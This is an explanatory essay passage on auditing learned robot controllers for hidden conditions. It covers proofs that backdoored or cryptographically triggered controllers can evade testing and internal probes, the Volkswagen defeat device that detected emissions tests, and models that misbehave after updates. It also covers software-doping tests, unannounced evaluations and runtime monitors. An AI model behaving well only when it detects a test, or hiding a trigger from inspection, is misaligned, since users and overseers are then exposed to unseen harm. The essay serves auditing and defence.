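The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that the hidden condition never occurs in the tests, in which case the two controllers give the same results. Their risks in use differ by δL, so an estimate close to one controller's risk is far from the other's. In the battery example, the error is at least 4.3 percentage points after 150 tests and 3.0 after 500. The bound can understate the error. With no tests, the best guess is 10%, which is wrong by 10 points for both controllers, while the formula gives only 5.

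Random testing takes 1,000 tests on average to meet this hidden condition once, 2,996 for a 95% chance of meeting it, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

Another theorem covers evaluators who choose each test after seeing the earlier results. Srivastava places the hidden condition at random among all possible inputs, so every test has the same chance ε of hitting it, whichever input the evaluator chooses. The error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). But random placement also makes the condition rare in use, so this bound is tiny. With ε = 0.001, L = 0.4 and 125 tests, it is less than 0.01 percentage points. The abstract on the preprint's listing page gives a much larger bound, δL/16, but Srivastava doesn't prove it in the paper. The theorem also doesn't prevent an assessor who suspects the battery from running tests with a low one.

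The third result uses cryptography. Each input contains two strings of n bits, and the hidden condition holds only if a secret function turns one into the other. A random test meets this condition with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone with the secret key can produce a matching pair whenever the robot is in use, perhaps as a printed code on a wall, while an evaluator without the key has practically no chance of finding one. The result requires that such functions exist and that the evaluator can't compute the one hidden inside the controller. It applies to sabotage rather than accidents, because someone has to put the matching codes in front of the robot.

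Srivastava also considers an evaluator with access to the controller's internals, who uses a probe to detect whether the hidden condition is active. The number of samples that is enough, both from tests and from use, is

18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

where γ is the quality of the probe (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect), r the permitted error and η the permitted chance of exceeding it. With γ = 0.8, r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is about 62,000 of each. An assessor who could observe the outcomes of runs in use wouldn't need the probe, since about 740 recorded runs would give the violation rate to the same accuracy.

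The correction for the probe's errors is also wrong when the hidden condition is rare. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, the condition is present in 1 of 1,000 inputs, and a violation occurs whenever it is present and never otherwise. The correction then gives the probability of a violation under the condition as about 1%, when it is actually 100%.

These mistakes suggest that nobody has reviewed the paper thoroughly. It is a single-author preprint from February 2026, with no journal or conference listed. The proof of the result on internals corrects the theorem halfway through. The only response seems to be a favourable summary on a personal blog, *אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם*. The first theorem is more reliable because it follows from a standard statistical argument with a short proof.

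### Which assumptions a robot controller meets

A test in these theorems is a single input and output. A whole rollout can count as one test, with its starting conditions and disturbances as the input, if the assessor resets the controller between runs.

The theorems also assume that the controller behaves exactly as normal whenever the hidden condition is absent. Someone could train a network to do this, but a fault learned by accident will often show up gradually. Controller B might pass obstacles slightly closer as its battery falls from 60% to 30%, and an assessor could notice this by plotting the robustness values against the battery level. Srivastava states that the bounds hold for worst-case controllers and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions.

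A robot receives hundreds of inputs per rollout. If each camera image independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a hidden condition, a rollout with 500 images would have a 39% chance of including at least one that did. A condition that stays the same throughout a rollout, such as the date or the building, is much easier to miss.

The theorems about testing a controller from outside assume that the evaluator never sees it in use. This assumption holds for an audit before sale, but not for a manufacturer that records its robots in service.

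Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still change in different ways when trained further, because they store the calculation differently. For example, one network may be a copy of the other with one layer multiplied by a matrix and the next by its inverse. According to *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, which studies language models, no test of outputs can distinguish a model that stays well behaved after an update from one that doesn't. Its experiments include models that pass all the standard tests and then behave badly after one harmless update. For a robot, this is a strong reason to repeat the audit after each update.

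### The diesel emissions case

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the Volkswagen Group of evading its emissions tests. In these tests, the car follows a prescribed speed profile on a dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn. The profiles are public so that independent parties can repeat the tests. One American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles.

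Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out how the cheating software operated. The engine's control unit, made by Bosch, tracked the time since the engine started and the distance driven. For each known test profile, it stored an upper and a lower limit on the distance at each time. If the distance went outside these limits, the software registered that no test was taking place and disabled some of the emission controls. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Bosch's documentation called the check an "acoustic condition".

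Some versions from December 2014 also checked the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to turn during a dynamometer test. The Fiat 500X had a simpler device based on a timer. Emissions tests are short, so a car can comply for the length of a typical test and pollute afterwards.

In terms of the seven premises, the measurements were accurate and the verdicts were correct, but the cars behaved differently on the road. Contag and colleagues conclude that software that causes this difference is nearly impossible to discover with tests of this kind. Road measurements revealed more, and European authorities investigated Fiat because its cars had much higher emissions on the road than in the official tests.

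A learned controller's behaviour could come to depend on the test setting without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a robot to be careful, but does all of that training in one laboratory, the network may associate careful behaviour with features of that laboratory. An audit in the same room would then find the robot careful, even if it might be careless elsewhere.

### Formal tests for software doping

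In software doping, a manufacturer deliberately makes software act against the interests of its users or society. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) proposed a hierarchy of formal definitions of "clean" software. Under a simple one, a program is clean if it gives the same outputs for any two standard inputs that count as equivalent. A printer that accepts its maker's cartridges but rejects compatible ones from another company is not clean.

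This definition doesn't restrict behaviour outside the standard inputs. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) gives the example of a small emission controller that switches to a different mode outside the test conditions and still counts as clean.

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore use a stricter definition called robust cleanness. It extends the standard behaviour to similar inputs, with a tolerance κᵢ for inputs and κₒ for outputs. Let i be a standard input sequence and i′ another sequence that has stayed within κᵢ of it so far. Then:

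- every output possible under i must have a counterpart under i′ that differs by at most κₒ;
- every output possible under i′ must have a counterpart under i that differs by at most κₒ.

Suppose κᵢ is 10 km/h and κₒ is 100 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. A car always emits 80 mg/km in the official test. On another drive, its speed stays within 10 km/h of the official profile, but it emits 400 mg/km. The difference of 320 mg/km exceeds κₒ, so the software is not robustly clean.

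Biewer and colleagues' program generates such drives, a person or robot carries them out as closely as possible, and the program checks the recording afterwards. One failed test shows a violation of the definition. If the software can respond to the same input in several ways, however, passing every test doesn't prove that it is clean. To check the first condition above, a tester would have to know every possible response under i′, but each run shows only one.

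The result also depends on the tolerances, which the manufacturer could publish or a regulator could set. Software that changes its behaviour just outside the input tolerance κᵢ would pass. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) expresses robust cleanness in signal temporal logic (STL), so falsification can search for a violation within the tolerance.

A similar test would work for robots. The assessor could take a standard benchmark scene, move each object by up to 2 cm, change the date and the battery level, and compare the results. Comparing peak forces or smallest distances would be better than comparing paths, because a safe robot might pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next.

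### Properties that no single trace can settle

Robust cleanness is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of several traces together. Another example is the rule that a robot must keep about the same distance from people whatever they are wearing. Suppose the robot passes someone in light clothes at 1.4 m and someone in dark clothes at 0.6 m. Both traces satisfy a 0.5 m minimum distance rule, and the difference shows only when they are compared. If the controller acts partly at random, the assessor needs many runs of each kind to rule out chance.

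Some hyperproperties can't be tested. Biewer and colleagues give the example of a system that acts partly at random and must be able to return any input unchanged. If it hasn't returned a particular input unchanged after 1,000 attempts, it may still do so on the next attempt. Testing therefore can't refute the property, and it can't confirm the property either if there are infinitely many inputs.

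Other problems arise with rules for runs that have no end. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot with several such rules, which differ in what a finite recording can show:

| Rule for an endless run | Can a finite trace prove it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the conference room while it is busy | No | Yes |
| Visit the break room at some point | Yes | No |
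| Keep returning to both offices forever | No | No |

LTLf gives a verdict on all three, but only for the recorded part of the run. A robot that has visited both offices ten times could still stop visiting them tomorrow. If the requirement sets a deadline, such as visiting each office every hour, a recording can at least show a violation.

Even with more systematic testing, rules still need deadlines. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a method that builds a model of a system from its responses, checks the model against the rules and tests any predicted violation on the real system. The evaluation leaves out rules with an open-ended "eventually" because checking them would require a known limit on the number of states the system can be in. Assuming too low a limit can give false assurance, and assuming too high a limit makes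 the method inefficient.

The method worked well for rules about things that must never happen, finding 96% of the violations in a difficult set of industrial benchmarks, even where it couldn't learn the full model. But the test systems had finite lists of inputs and outputs and always responded in the same way to the same sequence of inputs. A robot controller with camera images as inputs would first need drastic simplification. Pellen and colleagues say that even for finite systems, one can never be sure a learned model is correct without strong and usually unrealistic assumptions.

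### The case for and against access to internals

The emissions case is the strongest practical argument for examining a system's internals. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine software for pairs of curves used to recognise a test. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 software images and was at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on a dynamometer. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego news release that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore".

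It is doubtful whether this success would carry over to learned controllers. The engine software consisted of ordinary instructions, with the limits for recognising a test in identifiable tables, and documentation circulating among car enthusiasts explained its functions and variables. A neural network has no such tables, and Manganaris and colleagues describe learned robot policies as well known for their lack of interpretability. The search program also looked for only one kind of device, so it didn't automatically find timer-based ones like Fiat's.

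Worst-case arguments also apply to inspecting a network's internals. Some methods look for inputs that produce an unusual cluster of activity inside the network, and others look for a characteristic pattern in its weights. Srivastava argues that a carefully constructed hidden condition would leave neither of these signs. If the possibility of such a condition is a reason to distrust tests, it is also a reason to distrust a clean result from these methods.

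Defenders of behavioural testing can add that a robot injures people through its movements. An assessor who finds an unusual internal pattern still has to connect it to what the robot does to find out whether it is dangerous. This is a good reason to keep testing behaviour, but it doesn't answer the indistinguishability argument, which concerns behaviour that the tests never produced.

Some useful kinds of access don't require anyone to understand the network. An assessor with a copy of the controller can run it in scenes that the developer has never seen. A list of its inputs shows which cues it could use. The TurtleBot3 controller tested by Sakano and colleagues received only 24 distance readings and the direction and distance to its goal. A controller with only these inputs and no memory can't respond to the date or count its runs, though it might recognise the shape of the test arena.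 A VLA with cameras could use far more cues. An assessor can check either controller's input list in minutes, so developers have little excuse for withholding it.

### Varied and unannounced tests

An assessor can make a hidden condition more common in the tests without knowing what it is, by varying everything that could plausibly matter. If the delivery robot starts with a low battery in 5% of rollouts instead of 0.1%, the number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance of encountering a low battery falls from 2,996 to about 60. A 95% chance of seeing B violate the rule requires about 150, because B violates it in only 40% of low-battery rollouts.

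*Catching defeat devices*, a white paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation, presents a similar approach for cars. Its seven-step method uses vehicle tests, without access to the code, to look for suspicious changes in how the software controls emissions. The paper illustrates the method on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

Unannounced tests can establish more. If an assessor buys a robot anonymously and records it in an ordinary home, the developer can't prepare that robot for the test, and the controller receives almost the same inputs as in any other home. But assessors can't stage the most dangerous situations this way. They would use a dummy instead of a child, and a controller with cameras may respond differently to the two. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, published on the *Alignment Forum*, discusses the same problem for AI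 models in general and argues that such tests are reassuring only if the model can't reliably distinguish them from use.

### Recording in service

Recordings from service are the most direct test of the seventh premise because they show the controller in use. They are especially good at revealing conditions that are rare in tests but common in use. Controller B violates its rule in 20% of runs in use, so ten recorded runs have an 89% chance of including a violation, which the assessor can find without first guessing that the battery is the cause.

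Manufacturers may be legally required to record some of these data. But recordings can't prevent the first violations, and they provide little evidence about a condition that is rare everywhere, such as one that occurs in 1 in 100,000 runs.

A condition that affects all robots at once is worse than one that affects them separately. Suppose a controller starts violating a rule after a certain date. A company could expand its fleet in stages and plan to stop every robot after the first violation, but thousands might violate the rule within the same minute. Assessors can look for this particular fault by changing the date in tests.

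### Runtime monitors

A monitor that can intervene doesn't need to predict what the controller will do. If a separate distance sensor stops the delivery robot whenever it gets too close to an obstacle, it does so whether the robot got there because of a low battery, a secret code or an ordinary mistake. Such a monitor can be simple enough for engineers to inspect its internals and verify it, which is impractical for the controller.

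The monitor has to act before the violation. A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop, so to stay 0.5 m from a stationary obstacle it has to start braking at 0.75 m, or earlier if the sensor or brakes respond with a delay. The assessor then has to test the sensor, the brakes and the assumption that the obstacle is stationary. A person can step in front of the robot at 0.4 m, and no monitor can prevent that violation.

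Stopping must also be safe. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely in a corridor, but an arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil over someone's hand is still dangerous. For hazards that the monitor can't sense, such as raw food on a gripper, safety still depends on the controller.
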